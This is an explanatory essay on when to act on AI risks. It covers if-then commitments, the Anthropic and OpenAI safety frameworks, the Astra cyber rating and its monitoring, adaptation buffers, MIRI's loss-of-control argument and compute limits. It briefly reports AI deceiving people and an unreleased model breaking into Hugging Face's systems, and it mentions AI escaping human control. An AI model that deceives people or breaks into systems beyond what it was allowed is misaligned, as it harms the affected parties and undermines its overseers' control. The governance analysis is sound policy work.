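Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023, calls it an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and delay development or release until it does. His main example is the ability to guide someone without expertise through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model could do this would have to reliably prevent even determined users from getting such help. It would also have to protect the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could undo the model's training to refuse.

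People who disagree about when an ability will appear can accept the same commitment. Someone who thinks it will appear next year expects to need strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it never will expects to pay for little more than testing. A forecast is still useful because the safeguards may take years to build, and a company needs to know when to start. If the ability appears earlier than forecast, the commitment should make the company wait until the safeguards are ready rather than risk a disaster by going ahead without them.

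Testing is the weak point. The most informative experiment would be to give novices an AI model and see whether they could make the weapon, but nobody can responsibly do that. Developers instead use easier substitutes, such as exam questions or laboratory work with harmless materials. A model that fails the easier task probably can't do the dangerous one, but a developer learns much less when a model passes. Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin by requiring the safeguards once tests show that a model is close to having the dangerous ability.

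### What happened when models reached the thresholds

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. After more than two years, Anthropic (2026) judged that its own had partly worked. Because of the policy, the company had built filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

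In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company feared falling behind less careful rivals. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think honesty was better than a promise the company would not keep.

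The commitment had never been absolute, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Under a similar clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's revision, had suggested such clauses in 2024 to stop careful companies from losing to careless ones. But if one company drops its safeguards, these clauses could release the others from their commitments too.

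The clearest test of a threshold came in August 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is rated "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being checked.

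OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and said that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after it first decided that the model might be Critical.

The threshold was more than a public-relations exercise, because it led to expensive safeguards. But OpenAI described only delays and partial pauses, and it decided for itself which safeguards were adequate. It linked its two-week pause in some training mainly to an accident in which a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework now that models were reaching its highest thresholds. Because OpenAI can change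 the rules at that point, the framework does not really commit it in advance.

Governments have responded even less predictably. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating milestones as "trip wires" for automatic action, because AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years without any dramatic policy change. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that a commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI appeared to deceive people, which it has since done. It concludes that companies should pause now, as if they had made that commitment. The same history could also mean that people in 2020 would have chosen poor thresholds, since an ability that sounds alarming in advance may prove manageable.

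Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan, rather than for carrying one out automatically. One trigger is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Even this would be hard to judge, since METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about a day and a half of work to more than six weeks.

### Adaptation buffers

A trigger can also start preparations outside the company that built the model. Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the first model with a given ability is very expensive to train, but that matching it soon becomes much cheaper. Within a couple of years, a model with an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a good laptop. She argues that trying to keep the ability from criminals forever would require ever more intrusive surveillance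 and would probably fail, so governments should use the time before it spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to make society harder to attack.

Even without knowing the date, hospitals and power companies could improve their computer security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes reducing the harm an AI capability does once it has spread, because developers get harder to control as their number grows.

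Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting a specific ability earlier and by delaying its spread. Suppose experts can tell a year ahead that an AI model will be able to help novices attack power companies, and freely available models gain the same ability a year after the first model does. The companies then have a two-year buffer. If they need 18 months to improve their defences, they will finish in time. If AI progress doubles in speed and the buffer shrinks to one year, they could finish six months late, because faster AI does not necessarily make it faster to replace old equipment.

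OpenAI's limited release of GPT-6 Cyber is a small example of the same approach. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave the model to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had begun releasing fixes. This head start protects people only if developers finish the fixes and users install them before attackers have a similar model.

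Adaptation buffers also don't help if the first system is itself the danger, because the harm could begin before anyone else has a copy. Toner says her argument covers people misusing AI, and she is much less hopeful about adapting to machines that are smarter than people and escape human control.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI worry most about loss of control. They think it is easy to predict that smarter-than-human AI will be dangerous, but hard to predict when it will arrive. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that there is a strong chance nobody will know the date until it is too late for governments to respond together, and that governments will never act if they insist on certainty first.

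The evidence partly supports the view that warnings of dangerous AI won't come in time to act on them. Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed a biological threshold, and AI progress has sped up on several measures without much warning. But OpenAI recognised that Astra might be dangerous before releasing it, so warnings sometimes come in time for a company to respond. MIRI's argument depends only on the weaker claim that they won't come in time for an international agreement, which could take years to negotiate.

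Its critics reply that a mistaken ban would do serious harm too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could partly enforce those limits because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. A mistaken ban would also do the less visible damage that Sarma and colleagues fear from premature rules.

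Advanced AI has its own physical bottleneck, the huge clusters of chips used to train the most powerful models. Toner considers export controls on such chips much more realistic than trying to stop someone from running eight of them in a basement. But the bottleneck weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a government would have to lower its limit on computing power to a ninth of the original level after two years and to about 1/240 after five. A ban that also slowed research would ease this problem, though it would be even harder to enforce.

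These costs do not refute MIRI's argument. If smarter-than-human AI would probably kill everyone, even a very expensive and imperfect ban would be worthwhile. Critics who think such a disaster is very unlikely can reject the ban even if they expect human-level AI in two years.

### Warning time and reversibility

A simple comparison shows when a government should act now instead of waiting for a trigger. Let *p* be the chance that a dangerous ability appears during the next decade, and *q* the chance that a trigger would give enough warning to impose a rule in time. *H* is the harm the rule would prevent, and *C* is the extra cost of imposing it early. Assuming that the rule works, acting now is better when:

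*p* × (1 − *q*) × *H* > *C*

The table sets the harm at 100 and varies the other numbers.

| Chance of the dangerous ability | Cost of acting early | Act now if the trigger would fail more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 25% |
| 40% | 5 | 12.5% |
| 20% | 1, because the rule is easy to repeal | 5% |
| 20% | 25, because the rule is very hard to enforce | Never worthwhile |

If danger is twice as likely, half the failure rate is enough to justify acting now. Making the rule easy to repeal matters more in this example, because it cuts the cost to a fifth. Lawmakers who can't agree on a date could therefore agree on a rule that expires unless they renew it. But expiry lowers a rule's cost only if the rule's effects end when it does, and a start-up that closed because of the rule will not reopen.

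There is more reason to act early, rather than wait, when people couldn't repair the harm. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds only for severe harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable". Karnofsky thinks that when risks build up through many small incidents, people can often handle them by noticing and reacting. The next table applies this reasoning to each approach.

| Approach | Warning time it needs | Assumption about mistakes |
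|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Little for the quick projects, years for the slow ones | Losing part of the investment is acceptable |
| Policies useful on any date | Usually several years | Starting too early wastes little |
| If-then commitments | Enough to test the model and add safeguards | The harm will not begin before the safeguards are ready |
| Adaptation buffers | Enough to build defences before the ability spreads | The first model is safe in its developer's hands |
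| Acting now | Little or none | The harm is harder to undo than the rule |

AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the warning time for every other danger. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If the company took three months to confirm this, AI would advance in that time as far as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace. Another test, intended as an earlier sign, is an AI that does research better than people can.

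Anthropic's version 3.0 set a lower threshold: AI that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic used a different baseline, but its wide interval shows how hard it would be to tell whether a model had crossed such a threshold. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s. They want the leading companies to use the same method to track how much of their research AI is doing, though they expect some to resist because the figures could invite regulation.
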